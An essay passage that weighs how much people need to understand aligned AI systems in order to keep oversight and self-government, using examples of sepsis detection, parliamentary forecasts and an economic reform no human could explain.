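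An aligned AI system could still miss cases of sepsis, break down or lose power. People would also need to check that systems remained aligned after each update. But they might no longer need to understand everything the systems did. They could concentrate on the evidence for alignment and on keeping essential services running without AI. That would still be hard, but it is a much smaller task than understanding all the science and software that AI produces.

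Self-government is harder to hand over, however good the AI is. Heidari and Mohseni compare an AI system that can identify what people value to one that can predict an election perfectly. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from people deliberating and voting. This is a convincing argument that people should make the decision, but it doesn't show that they have to understand every system that carries it out.

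Self-government requires people to understand their choices, but often requires much less understanding of the AI systems that inform them. A parliament choosing between shorter hospital waiting lists and lower taxes needs to know what each option would do and who would gain or lose, but not how the forecasting model's neurons work. Members should be able to challenge the forecast, and an aligned AI system would presumably help them by pointing out the forecast's weakest assumptions.

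Suppose the best economic reform an AI system could recommend had long-term effects that it could describe only in concepts nobody could learn, even from an AI teacher. Voters might still approve the reform because the system's earlier advice had turned out well. They would be choosing an adviser rather than a plan, as they already do to some extent when they elect a representative. But a representative's opponents can usually explain what is wrong with a plan, and no human could do that for this reform.
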